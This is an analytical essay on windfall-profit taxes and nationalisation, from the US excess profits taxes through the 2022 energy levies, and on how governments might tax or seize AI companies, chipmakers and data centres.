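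In the United States, the choice of how to measure excess profits became a fight over how long the tax would last. Profits could be compared with pre-war profits, which makes sense only near a war, or with a fixed return on capital, which can be used indefinitely. According to the tax journal Tax Notes, Claude Kitchin, chair of the House tax-writing committee, insisted on the capital method because he wanted a permanent check on monopolies. Treasury officials preferred the pre-war comparison, and one of them, Russell Leffingwell, complained that Kitchin's version "exempts capital and burdens brains, ability and energy".

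Congress combined both methods in the law for 1918. A company calculated one tax of 30% to 65% on returns on capital above roughly 8%, and another of 80% on profits above its 1911–13 average, and paid whichever was larger. A Treasury study found that under the capital method, large corporations inflated the capital on their books, which raised their tax-free allowance, while small businesses were less able to do so.

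In 1917 the Senate Finance Committee expected income and war-profits taxes to supply about half of the following year's tax revenue. Mehrotra (2010) finds in *Lawyers, Guns & Public Monies* that income and profits taxes supplied roughly half of federal revenue in fiscal year 1919, though that share includes personal income tax.

Congress revived the excess profits tax in 1940 and let companies choose how to calculate the profits exempt from it. Rates initially ranged from roughly 20% to 50% (Tax Notes, 2022) and later reached 95%, though the government credited back a tenth of the tax after the war. According to Hebous and colleagues, the tax raised about 22% of federal receipts in 1943. Under the past-earnings method, a company's exemption rose by 8% of any capital it added (Avi-Yonah, 2020), so it could earn a normal return on a new factory without paying the tax.

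A tax that spares normal returns can still encourage waste. At a net rate of 85.5%, owners lost only $14.50 when their company wasted $100. Treasury Secretary Carter Glass had already complained about wasteful spending under the first tax. In 1945 Fred Vinson, then Treasury secretary, told Congress that "calling profits excessive does not make them excessive", and called the tax the strongest obstacle to converting industry back to peacetime work.

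Companies kept investing in both wars. *Financing investment spikes in the years surrounding World War I* finds that American firms sharply increased their investment while the first tax applied, mostly with borrowed money. In a survey after the Korean War, during which Congress had brought back the tax, the great majority of companies said it had not changed how much they spent on plant and equipment (quoted in Magalhães and De Lillo). But wartime demand would have drawn investment under almost any tax, and in the Second World War the government paid for about four-fifths of new war plant. The wartime experience is therefore a poor guide to what an 85% tax would do in peacetime.

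### A tax on the price of oil

From 1971 the US government held down the price of domestic oil. By 1979 companies were selling oil from older fields for about $6 a barrel, roughly a third of the uncontrolled price. President Jimmy Carter wanted to lift the controls, and many people doubted that Congress would accept this unless a tax recovered some of the companies' gain.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s* describes a tax that producers paid on the difference between the selling price of their oil and a base price that rose with inflation. For large companies, the rate was 70% on oil from fields already producing before 1979. Congress was in effect trying to tax rent and spare quasi-rent. It taxed newly discovered oil at a lower rate, eventually 22.5%, because it thought a higher price might bring more new oil to market but would do little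 to raise output from old fields.

In 1980 oil sold for an average of $32.37, and the base price for old fields was $12.81. A large company therefore owed about $13.70 in windfall tax on each barrel. Deducting this from its taxable income saved the company about $6.30 in income tax, so the government gained a net $7.40. By 1988 oil had fallen to $13.25 and the base price had risen to $19.54, so the company owed no windfall tax.

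Officials had forecast that the tax would raise $393 billion over fiscal years 1980 to 1990, but it raised $80 billion. After subtracting lost income tax and the tax on the government's own oil, the net gain was about $38 billion, compared with a forecast of $223 billion. Revenue fell short mainly because some forecasters had expected oil to reach $50 or $60 a barrel by 1985. A windfall tax should raise little once the windfall has gone, so the fault lay more with the forecasts than with the tax, though the shortfall was still a serious problem for anyone who had planned to spend the money.

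The tax probably reduced production too. The Congressional Research Service estimates a loss of between 1.2% and 8% of domestic output. The range is wide because it reflects different assumptions about how strongly producers respond to prices, rather than observations of what they did. Unlike a tax on rent, the tax applied to barrels that were expensive to produce, though the law limited it to 90% of the net income from each barrel.

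### Britain's tax on privatised utilities

Between 1984 and 1996 British governments sold the state's telephone, gas, water and electricity companies, often at prices the public later considered far too low. In 1997 a new Labour government imposed a one-off tax on these companies. Officials took a company's average annual profit over its first four years in private hands, multiplied it by nine, subtracted the company's sale price, and taxed the difference at 23%.

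Suppose the state sold a water company for £1 billion, and the company then earned an average of £200 million a year. Nine times £200 million is £1.8 billion, which exceeds the sale price by £800 million. The company would owe 23% of that excess, or £184 million.

The tax worked like a tax on profit, although its formula was written as a tax on value. Each extra £100 of profit over the four years would have raised average annual profit by £25, the calculated value by £225 and the tax by £51.75. A company owed nothing if its average annual profit was a ninth of the sale price or less. The tax therefore took about 52% of profits above an annual return of about 11% on the sale price. The US Supreme Court accepted this reasoning when it let an American owner credit the tax against its US income tax.

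The tax raised about £5.2 billion, close to the forecast. It should have distorted companies' decisions very little, because it applied to profits from years that had already ended. The water company owes £184 million whether it builds a new reservoir or cancels one, so the tax gives it no reason to do either.

This holds only if nobody expects another such tax. If managers think there is a one-in-four chance that the government will apply the same formula to the next four years' profits, they will expect to lose about £13 of each extra £100 they earn, and some projects will no longer be worthwhile. Bidders in the next privatisation would also offer less, so the state could lose some of what it gained in tax through lower sale proceeds.

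The tax also missed many of the people who received the windfall. Investors who bought shares cheaply at the original sale and then sold them at a profit kept their gains. The cost fell on whoever owned the shares when the market began to expect the tax, including people who had paid full price.

### The taxes after 2022

Energy prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In May, Britain announced an energy profits levy of 25% on North Sea oil and gas producers, on top of existing taxes of 40%. The government expected the levy to raise about £5 billion in its first year, and the Centre for Progressive Policy's *Funding fair growth* reports that it raised roughly that amount.

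The original levy came with generous tax relief for investment. Under the special allowances then in force, a company that spent £100 on a new field could save about £91 in tax. It paid the remaining £9 and would keep 35% of any income from the field, so it broke even if the field earned £25, ignoring the delay before the income arrived. If the levy expired before then, the field needed to earn only £15. Hebous and colleagues call this "gold-plating" and warn that it can make companies invest earlier or build projects that are not worth their cost. Later budgets cut the allowance and raised the levy's rate to 38%, bringing the combined rate to 78%. According to the Georgia Tech article, the tax should raise about £8 billion in 2026, roughly double its 2024–25 revenue.

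The European Union required its members to charge fossil fuel companies a "solidarity contribution" of at least 33%, or to adopt an equivalent measure. The contribution applied to profits more than 20% above a company's average for the previous four years. It raised €26.15 billion, slightly more than the roughly €25 billion the European Commission had predicted.

Il Foglio's *Out-of-this-world windfall profits to fund otherworldly promises* (2026) points out that the baseline made almost any profit count as "extra" at a company that had previously made losses. A company that earned 100 in each of the four baseline years and then 120 would owe nothing. If another company lost 200 in the pandemic year and earned a total of 200 over the other three, its average would be zero, so it would owe at least 33 on a later profit of 100, even though it had earned less than the first company both in the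 baseline years and afterwards.

An older Italian tax provides the best evidence on how companies respond in peacetime. In 2008 Italy added a surcharge, the "Robin Hood tax", to the income tax of energy companies with revenues above a threshold. *Taxing Big Firms' Extra Profits* (Rizzo, Secomandi and colleagues, 2025) compared companies just above the threshold with companies just below it. It found that the tax reduced neither investment nor profits, and that companies did not pass it on to their workers or hold down their revenues to avoid it. This is a much better test than asking managers, although companies near the threshold may respond differently from the largest ones, which have more ways to move money abroad.

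In March 2026 the conflict with Iran pushed oil above $100 a barrel and revived the debate over windfall taxes. By August five EU countries were calling for another contribution. One bill in the US Congress would take everything above $75 a barrel until the fighting ended and the price fell. Another would raise the tax on share buybacks by large oil and gas companies from 1% to 25%.

The 49 largest companies were on course for a windfall of about $272 billion, equal to some 70% of their annual investment budgets, but they had barely changed their investment and were letting the cash build up. Industry groups said that windfall taxes would deter investment, but because companies weren't investing the extra money, a tax on this year's windfall looks fairly harmless, unless they come to expect one in every boom.

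### Windfalls booked in tax havens

A national tax usually applies only to profits that a company reports in that country. *When Extractive Profits End up in Tax Havens*, a policy note from the International Tax Observatory (Chiocchetti, Moreau-Kastler and colleagues, 2026), examined where 77 oil, gas and mining multinationals reported their profits. The companies recorded about 12 cents of each dollar of profit in tax havens. During commodity booms, they recorded about 20 cents of each extra dollar there.

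The companies had a large incentive to shift profits to havens, where their subsidiaries paid an average effective tax rate of about 6%, compared with 33% in countries where the companies extracted oil or minerals. A group can shift profits by having a haven subsidiary insure its other subsidiaries, lend to them, or buy their oil and resell it, at prices that leave more of the profit in the haven. Some of the increase in haven profits during booms may not come from profit shifting, since a trading subsidiary would earn more when prices are volatile even if the group set every price fairly.

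If a fifth of each windfall dollar escapes the tax, a 33% levy collects about 26 cents per dollar instead of 33. That loss would not by itself explain the shortfall in France, which expected about €200 million from its version of the EU contribution and received €69 million. Spain instead taxed energy companies' turnover, which is harder to shift, and raised around €1.1 billion. But a turnover tax also falls on companies that earn no rent.

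Chiocchetti and colleagues suggest two other tax bases, one of which is a multinational's worldwide excess profit. A country could tax a portion of that profit equal to its share of the company's sales. If a company had $10 billion in excess profit worldwide and made 5% of its sales in France, France would apply its tax to $500 million of that profit, wherever the company had recorded it. Hebous and colleagues estimate that a 10% tax of this kind, applied by all countries, would add about 16% to global corporate tax revenue. A country that adopted the tax alone would probably violate its tax treaties.

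The other tax base is the rise in a company's market value, which anyone can observe and which does not depend on where the company reports its profits.

### Whether temporary taxes last

Companies often object that a temporary tax will become permanent. The record offers only limited support.

| Tax | Planned end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US excess profits, 1917 | Disputed; Kitchin wanted it to be permanent | Congress repealed it in 1921 |
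| US excess profits, 1940 | After the emergency | Congress repealed it in 1945 |
| US oil, 1980 | 1993 at the latest | Congress repealed it in 1988 |
| British utilities, 1997 | One-off | The government never repeated it |
| Italian "Robin Hood" tax, 2008 | None | The Constitutional Court ended it in 2015 |
| British energy levy, 2022 | December 2025 | Later budgets moved the end to 2028, then to 2030 |
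| EU contribution, 2022 | One-off | It lapsed, but five countries want another |

Only the British levy has continued past its planned end date. In November 2025 the government announced a permanent successor, a charge on revenue when oil or gas prices pass a set level. Italy's tax was permanent from the beginning. FIRSTonline reports that it raised €2.8 billion in 2011–12. The court later struck it down, partly because it was presented as a tax on extra profits but applied to all of a company's income (International Tax Review's *Italy*).

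The objection is stronger if it means that such taxes come back. Congress revived its excess profits tax twice. Il Foglio's *Shooting themselves in the foot over extra profits* (2026) lists Italian levies on energy companies in 2022 and 2023, a tax on banks' windfalls in 2023, and later increases in a business tax on banks, insurers and energy companies. A sensible investor in Italy would expect more such taxes.

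Wars also left governments better able to tax. Mehrotra finds that the staff of the US tax bureau grew from about 4,000 in 1913 to nearly 16,000 in 1920, and later settled far above its pre-war level. The lawyer Amos Pinchot predicted in 1917 that much of any big wartime income tax was "going to stick". He was broadly right about income tax, but the tax on excess profits did not last.

A permanent tax does not necessarily deter investment. Hebous and colleagues prefer a permanent tax on true rent because a temporary one encourages companies to shift income and spending between years. Christensen, Khalfan and colleagues (2025) also propose a permanent tax in *How to Increase Taxes on Fossil Fuel Profits*, a report for the charity Oxfam. The tax would take half of large companies' profits above a 10% return on assets, and they estimate that it would raise $681 billion a year outside the fossil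 fuel industry. Whether it deterred investment would depend mainly on how well the 10% matched the return investors needed, which is surely higher for a risky new company than for a supermarket.

### What carries over to AI

Chipmakers fit the older taxes fairly well. Memory chips are standard enough to have a market price, and Samsung, SK Hynix and NVIDIA have long financial records from before the AI boom. Frontier AI companies are much harder to tax in these ways. They set their own prices, and a company might cut the price of using its models while its profits rise. In that case, a tax triggered by high prices, like the American one of 1980, would not apply.

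Past earnings are not a very useful baseline for excess profit either. Anthropic has lost money in most years since it was founded, so the EU's formula would count nearly all of any profit it made as excess. Comparing profits with past earnings also assumes that conditions will return to normal, as they do after a war or an oil shock. If AI profits become large, few people expect them to fall back to 2023 levels.

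A fixed return on capital would suit a lasting boom better, but officials would have to measure that capital. Much of an AI company's value lies in its models and its researchers' knowledge, which its accounts record poorly or not at all. Hebous and colleagues note that such assets are also easy to move between countries. A model's legal owner can be a subsidiary almost anywhere, so AI companies could probably shift a larger share of their profits than oil companies do.

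Taxing the rise in market value would avoid most of these problems, but a company might not have the cash to pay. Anthropic's value rose by around $700 billion between its November 2026 share offering and December 4. A 10% tax on that gain would be $70 billion, about as much as the company's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic would have to pay in shares or borrow the money, and the government would need a rule for what happened if the share price then fell.

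How a windfall tax treats losses may matter most. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian business newspaper, objects that recent windfall taxes, unlike Britain's in the early 1980s, give companies nothing in bad years. Suppose an AI company loses 20 a year for three years and then earns 40 a year for two, for a total profit of 20. If the state takes half of each profitable year's income and ignores the losses, it collects 40 and leaves the company with a net loss of 20.

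If the company can carry its losses forward, the state taxes only the surplus of 20. That still overstates the true rent, because investors waited years for their money. If they needed a 10% return and the losses grow by 10% a year until the company uses them, the taxable amount falls to 3.9. Norway's refunds and Australia's interest on past costs both account for this wait. Ordinary US corporate tax lets companies carry losses forward but pays no interest on them, so a windfall tax with the same rules would tax about five times the true rent in this example.

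## Whether AI companies can be held in place like an oil field

Taxes and seizures work best on property that can't move, such as an oil well. AI companies own or rent several different kinds of assets, and only some would still be there and still be useful after a dispute with a government. The table gives rough judgements of how each compares with an oil field.

| Asset | How much money is sunk | How long it keeps its value | Whether it can leave | Whether a state could run it |
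|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil field | Nearly all | Decades | No | Usually, though less efficiently |
| Data-centre buildings and power contracts | Nearly all, mostly by landlords | Decades | No | Yes |
| Chips | Part, since used chips have buyers | About five years | Yes, by freight | Yes, if it can get replacements |
| Model weights | All | Months | Yes, as a file | Until rivals overtake them |
| Code, data and other intellectual property | All | Months to years | Yes | Partly |
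| Staff | Little | While they keep up with the field | Yes, at short notice | Only if they stay |
| Customers | Little | While the model is competitive | Yes, often at once | Only with a competitive model |

### Buildings, chips and unpaid bills

A data centre is the closest thing in AI to an oil field. The building and its grid connection are worth little for any other purpose, and ordinary contractors could keep them running. But AI companies mostly rent their data centres. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic buys computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres, but even there partners will secure the sites and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years. It has also built software that spreads its work across chips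 from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD.

A government that hosts a data centre therefore has a lot of power over the building's owner but less over the AI company that rents it. If the government raises its electricity tax, the owner can't move the building, but the AI company can rent elsewhere when its lease allows. For now, the shortage of computing power helps the government, because an AI company that can't find capacity elsewhere has to pay.

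The roughly $895 billion of spending commitments that Anthropic disclosed are promises of future payment, unlike the money an oil company has already sunk into a field. About $214 billion of that total depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate (Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026)). A later filing raised the total to $900.9 billion, with about half falling before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026)).

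The commitments tie Anthropic to its suppliers, not to any government. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate, and some agreements may require payment even for capacity it doesn't use. If a government seized the company and its quarterly revenue of $17 billion then halved every three months, the company would take in about $32 billion in the first year, less than half of what it owed. But Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, as Nolan reports, so a new owner could pay for a while if the lenders kept the credit open.

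Chips are easier to seize and reuse. jhallard, the blogger who worked at a frontier company, thinks a government could move existing computing capacity to another company within weeks, whereas new chip orders take months or years. But chips age quickly. Large cloud companies usually write off their servers over five or six years, so a state that took a three-year-old data centre would soon need new chips. A foreign state would probably have to buy them from American companies, and the US government could refuse to license the exports.

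### Weights, methods and people

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training. They fit in a file, so the company can copy them to another country, and a government that gets hold of them can copy them too. A state that seizes an oil well has all its oil, but a state that seizes a copy of a model competes with the company that still has the original. The state could use the model for its own purposes, but it couldn't charge much for something customers can buy elsewhere.

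The state could order the company to stop selling the model, but the model would still lose its lead, as in jhallard's scenario, and within a year hobbyists might be running an equally good model on their own machines.

A government could also seize code, datasets and training methods and give them to a company it preferred. jhallard argues that a rival can use extra chips immediately but may struggle with improvements designed around another company's models. The most valuable knowledge isn't written down. Meta hired leading researchers from its competitors with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars but, according to jhallard, still had not caught up by early 2026. If hiring the right people isn't enough, a state that keeps most of a seized company's staff may also fall behind.

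Many researchers would not stay. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and some senior researchers are already rich enough to ignore a pay cut or a bonus. Governments have some power over researchers on visas, since they could speed up renewals for those who work at an approved company.

But moving to another company is much easier than moving to another country. If the US government took over only Anthropic, its researchers could join a rival in the same city. If it took over every frontier company at once, researchers would have to emigrate, leave the field or work for the state. The threat of resignation therefore protects a single company from takeover better than it protects the whole industry.

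Customers can leave even faster than staff. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its revenue depends mainly on how much customers use its models, and that much of this revenue is not under long-term contract. Price cuts and discounts already cost the company about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Foreign customers might also leave a state-run company for political reasons. The Cairo Review argues that greater US government power over model releases makes open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive because customers see them as less exposed to decisions in Washington.

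### What a seized model would earn

The seizure rule shows how much this matters. Suppose an oil field and an AI company each earn a rent of 100 a year. The state taxes both at 25% and values all later years together at nine times a normal year. If it seizes neither, each is worth 25 + 225 = 250 to the state.

If the state seizes the oil field and loses 40% of the rent through worse management, it still gets 60 + 540 = 600. If seizure costs one and a half years' rent (150), as in the earlier example, the state comes out 200 ahead.

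Now suppose the state seizes the AI company and the research team leaves. The existing model earns the usual 25 in the first quarter, but its income then halves each quarter as rivals overtake it, for a total of 50. After the cost of seizure, the state is 350 worse off than if it had left the company alone.

A home state might lose less, because the customers could move to other companies that it also taxes. In the best case, domestic rivals would earn the remaining 950 of the total rent of 1,000 and pay about 238 in tax. The state would then collect 288 in all, but that gain of 38 over what it collected before is far less than the 150 that the seizure cost. A foreign host state would not collect the rivals' tax if they book their profits elsewhere.

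The example leaves out military value, which could justify a seizure that loses money. It also assumes the profits come from being ahead of competitors. If a company's profits came mainly from customers who found it hard to switch, a seized model could earn money for much longer.

### When AI does the research

The team's departure matters so much because people still build the next model, though that may change. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of the company's research that is done by AI. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

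"Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that more than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration between people and Claude, but that Claude did none of it entirely alone. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its records for July, and Claude rated how automated each kind of work was. A company's own model is not an ideal judge, but the rise since February is large enough that moderate errors would not erase it.

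An outside assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also found a large effect. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance (Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

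If AI can take over the research, a state that seizes a company gets its future models as well as its present one. If *k* is the share of its normal earnings that the company could sustain under state control, seizure brings in 1,000*k* and costs 150, while leaving the company alone brings in 250. The state therefore earns more from seizure when *k* is above 40%. In the example where everyone left, *k* was 5%.

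The 26% figure counts work that people still supervised, so it is not an estimate of *k*. A company that had automated three-quarters of its tasks could also still stall without the people who did the rest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a model into engineering (such as writing code and overseeing training) and research. jhallard expects software engineering to need fewer people before research does, and considers it an open question whether AI can replace the core researchers, so the last 50 people at a company might keep enormous leverage.

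Faster research also makes a seized model obsolete sooner. If rivals improved twice as fast and the model's earnings halved about every six weeks, it would earn about 25 in total instead of 50. Partial automation could therefore make seizure less attractive for a time, because rivals would speed up while the state would still need the staff. Seizure would become attractive only once the automated research kept working under new management.

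At that point, a frontier company would mainly need computing power, electricity and a working research system. The first two are fixed in place, at least for a few years, so automation would make AI companies more like oil companies.

It would also leave fewer people to persuade. jhallard argues that government pressure breaks a company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers, while one that depends on 15 executives looks more like a defence contractor, which governments know how to manage. Control of Anthropic's board rests on two special shares. Porcaro explains that one lets a trust appoint a majority of the directors and the other gives a founders' company 50.1% of the votes, though neither carries a claim on the profits. If a government took both shares today, the engineers might leave. If it waited until it no longer needed most of them, it could take control without destroying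 what it wanted. jhallard considers this perhaps the most likely outcome over longer periods.

### Home states

Most governments will never be able to seize a frontier company, but many could tax one. The company's home country is best placed to do so. Google pays more than 80% of its corporate taxes in the United States but earns less than half of its revenue there, according to *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* by the Windfall Trust, a non-profit concerned with AI's economic effects. The Trust expects companies such as OpenAI to follow the same pattern.

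An American company can't easily escape US taxes by moving its legal headquarters abroad. Under a 2004 law, the United States still treats a company as American for tax purposes if its old shareholders own at least 80% of the new foreign parent. A new company could start abroad, but it would lack much of the investment and staff that have made the existing ones valuable.

The home state can also tax shareholders and employees, who may become rich long before the company makes a profit. *The States Getting a Tax Revenue Windfall From the AI Boom* (Marsden, 2026) reports that California expects $53 billion more over three budget years than it had assumed in 2025, and that analysts in its state senate link the increase to capital gains from AI. A fall in share prices could quickly reverse the gain, and California still forecasts deficits.

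China is also a home state, but its government faces far fewer legal constraints. The Cairo Review describes how the Chinese government can influence AI companies through cybersecurity reviews, model registration, data rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power. In 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, so China may also find it easier to keep staff from leaving.

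Even so, China has usually obtained money from its technology companies without seizing them. In 2021, during a regulatory campaign against large technology companies, its competition authority fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion. Alibaba later pledged 100 billion yuan (about $15.5 billion) to the government's "common prosperity" drive, under pressure, but kept its business. China also passed a law in 2025 reaffirming the role of private companies. Even where legal constraints are weak, seizure is evidently unattractive when officials can get much of what they want by other means.

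### States that host data centres

Hosting a data centre brings in much less. In July 2026 Virginia began charging data centres 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity. A campus that used one gigawatt all year would owe about $96 million. Wisconsin's new campus for OpenAI and Oracle is nearly that large and costs $15 billion, so a similar tax would come to less than 1% of the construction cost each year. Virginia's general budget can receive at most $600 million a year from the tax, and any excess goes into a fund to refund the operators.

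An electricity tax, like a token tax, does not depend on how much rent the company earns. The host could tax a model's profits only if the company reported them there rather than wherever it holds the intellectual property.

American states have competed for data centres by offering tax breaks. Wisconsin may forgo $1.5 billion in sales tax between 2024 and 2028. But Minnesota and North Carolina have ended their sales-tax exemptions for data centres' electricity, so operators who chose a site partly for its tax treatment now have to pay the tax. This is the obsolescing bargain on a small scale, as North Carolina expects only about $21 million from the change in its first full budget year. Other states, including Ohio and Arizona, have moved to pause or restrict new tax breaks, which doesn't break any promise to a company that has already built.

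### States that host chipmakers

South Korea and Taiwan are better placed, because chipmakers earn most of today's large AI profits. A chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and can't move, so it resembles an oil field more closely than anything an AI company owns. But it needs foreign machinery, spare parts and a new generation of designs every few years. Both countries are also dealing with their own companies rather than foreign ones.

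Ordinary tax already brings them a lot of revenue. At South Korea's top national corporate tax rate of 25%, SK Hynix would owe nearly $16 billion on its operating profit of $62.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, before deductions and credits. But since 2025 large companies have been able to claim a tax credit for 20% of what they spend on chip plants. If all of the $599 billion that Samsung and SK Hynix plan to invest in their new hub qualified, the credit would be worth about $120 billion.

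The company's workers have claimed a share as well. In September 2025 SK Hynix agreed to put 10% of its annual operating profit into staff bonuses, without a cap on individual payments. At the operating profit of the third quarter of 2026, this would set aside more than $6 billion a quarter. The state collects part of this through income tax.

In Taiwan, the argument has been over who should receive the extra tax revenue. After tax receipts far exceeded the forecast in 2024, opposition parties pushed through a payment of NT$10,000 (roughly $325) to every resident. The government objected at first but paid it in late 2025. Taiwan's state development fund also owns about 6% of TSMC, which manufactures NVIDIA's leading processors, so the state receives dividends as well as tax.

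Either government could ask for more, but both rely on the United States for defence and export markets. An export tax on memory chips would raise costs for American AI companies, and Washington could respond with tariffs. Americans would have weaker grounds to object to a higher tax on the chipmakers' profits, since it would fall mainly on Korean or Taiwanese companies.

### States with only customers

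Most countries have no frontier company, no leading chipmaker and few large data centres. They can still tax what their residents buy. About 170 countries have a value-added tax (Bloomberg Government, *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, 2026), and they could extend it to digital services it doesn't yet cover. But customers generally bear such a tax, so it takes little from the AI company's profit.

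Some countries try to tax the company itself with a *digital services tax*, which takes a percentage of the revenue a large technology company earns from the country's users, wherever the company reports its profits. France charges 3%, mainly on online advertising and marketplaces, and Britain charges 2% on search engines, social media and marketplaces. An AI company that sells subscriptions falls largely outside these categories, so governments would have to widen them to tax it.

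These taxes take the largest share of profit from the least profitable companies. A 3% tax on revenue takes a fifth of the profit from a company with a 15% margin, which was Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan. It takes less than 4% of the profit from a company with an 80% margin.

The United States regards digital services taxes as discrimination against its companies. After France introduced its tax in 2019, the US government announced 25% tariffs on $1.3 billion of French goods, but suspended them before they took effect. In August 2025, two months after Canada gave up its own tax, President Trump threatened to impose tariffs on other countries that kept theirs and to restrict their access to American technology and chips. The threat to withhold chips is especially serious for a country without its own AI industry, because its companies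 need the products it is trying to tax. France and Britain have nevertheless kept their taxes.

### The global minimum tax

Countries have also tried to agree on common rules. More than 140 joined a plan negotiated through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. One part, known as Pillar One, would let countries tax the largest companies based on where their customers are. It would cover a quarter of each company's profit above a 10% margin.

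Suppose an AI company has revenue of $200 billion and profit of $100 billion, and makes 5% of its sales in Brazil. Under Pillar One, the first $20 billion of profit would be exempt. A quarter of the remaining $80 billion is $20 billion, and Brazil could tax 5% of that, or $1 billion. At a rate of 25%, it would collect $250 million. Pillar One has stalled, mainly because of American objections.

The other part, Pillar Two, is a minimum tax of 15% on multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a group pays only 5% on its profits in a tax haven, the haven can collect the missing 10%. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

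American companies have largely escaped the last two steps. In 2025 Congress considered raising taxes by up to 20 percentage points on investors and companies from countries whose taxes it considered unfair. It dropped the idea after the other G7 countries agreed to exempt companies with American parents from those steps. The wider group of countries accepted this in January 2026. A haven can still raise its own tax to 15% and keep the money, so the exemption doesn't make American companies' foreign profits tax-free. But a country where an AI company has customers and reports no profit gets none of that tax.

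The Windfall Trust proposes building on both parts. It would raise the share of profits that customers' countries can tax under Pillar One from 25% to as much as 50%, which would double Brazil's revenue in the example to $500 million. It would also gradually raise the minimum rate for the largest and most profitable multinationals above most countries' ordinary rates. Countries could then set lower rates for smaller companies, making the system progressive. The Trust roughly estimates that a 25% minimum would bring in at least $400 billion a year.

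Taxing larger profits at a higher rate differs from taxing rent, because a large profit can be an ordinary return on a large investment. A company that earns $100 billion on $2 trillion of its investors' money has a return of 5%, while one that earns $10 billion on $20 billion has a return of 50%. The proposal could tax the first more heavily even though only the second is clearly earning rent. It would also give large companies a reason to split up on paper, as the Windfall Trust acknowledges.

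The bigger obstacle is that the United States would have to accept higher foreign taxes on its own companies, and it has just obtained an exemption from a much milder version. The Windfall Trust presents the plan as long-term and hopes that upheaval from AI would make governments more willing to cooperate. But if AI profits became very large, the United States would have more to lose by sharing them, so it might become less willing.

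## What a constitutional government can take from its own companies

Most government takeovers in oil and mining have been of foreign-owned companies, but the leading American AI companies would be dealing with their own government. A domestic owner can't appeal to another government or an investment treaty, so its only recourse is its own country's courts and elections. Rich democracies have nationalised domestic companies many times. They have nearly always paid the owners, who have mainly disputed the price.

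### Britain, 1946–51

After winning the 1945 election, Britain's Labour government nationalised the Bank of England, coal, electricity, gas, the railways and finally steel. By 1950 nationalised industries and services, including hospitals, employed about 2.4 million people, a tenth of the working population (Abramovitz and Eliasberg, *The Nationalized Industries and Services*, 1957).

High profits had little to do with Britain's decision to nationalise coal, rail and electricity. The coal pits needed new equipment, the railways were losing traffic to lorries, and local authorities already owned about two-thirds of the electricity supply. The government wanted more investment and secure jobs. Britain's experience is therefore better evidence of how a democracy pays for the companies it takes than of why it takes them.

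Ministers used share prices to set compensation for the railways. Hansard (1946), the record of Parliament, gives the rule as the average price over six days in November 1946, or the average for February to July 1945 if that was higher. The earlier period came before Labour's victory, so it protected shareholders from any fall the election had caused. Shareholders received government stock of equal value, which they could sell freely.

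Some MPs complained that the stock would pay £25.5 million a year, when the companies had been receiving £43 million under a wartime agreement (Hansard). That 41% cut in income does not prove that the price was too low, because the £43 million was a fixed payment for wartime control, and people accept a lower return on a safe government bond than on a railway share. *'A very poor bag of physical assets'* (Crompton, 1996) tests the shareholders' complaint of "virtual confiscation" against the industry's longer-term performance, because the war had transformed its finances.

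Coal was harder to value. A tribunal awarded £164.7 million for the mines themselves but did not publish the profits it had assumed or how many years of profit the award represented (Hansard). Seven years after the takeover, the government had paid only £140 million of this sum (Hansard, 1954). Compensation for subsidiary assets was separate, and the final bill for coal came to £388 million (Hansard, 1973).

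A Conservative government later sold most of the steel and road haulage companies back to private owners. Labour nationalised steel again in 1967, and Hansard (1970) puts the cost at £678 million.

### France, 1982

France's constitution sets a stricter test. Article 17 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which still has constitutional force, allows the state to take property only for public necessity and in return for "just and prior" compensation. In December 1981 the Socialist government's majority in parliament voted to nationalise five industrial groups, 36 banks and two financial companies. Opposition members sent the law to the Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect.

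In its *Décision n° 81-132 DC du 16 janvier 1982*, France's Constitutional Council accepted the takeovers themselves. The government had said it needed the companies to fight unemployment and the economic crisis, and the Council would overrule parliament's view of what was necessary only if parliament had made an obvious error. But the Council struck down the price the state would pay for the companies.

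Parliament's formula for listed companies gave half the weight to the average share price over 1978–80, a quarter to net book value, and a quarter to ten times average profit. The Council held that owners were entitled to the value on the day of the transfer, ignoring any effect of the expected nationalisation. The formula missed this in several ways:

- It did not adjust the old share prices for inflation.
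- It treated rising and falling companies alike. If one share had climbed from 60 to 140 and another had dropped from 140 to 60, both would have averaged about 100.
- It left out subsidiaries' assets and profits, so the result depended on how a group arranged its accounts.
- It deprived the owners of their dividends for 1981.

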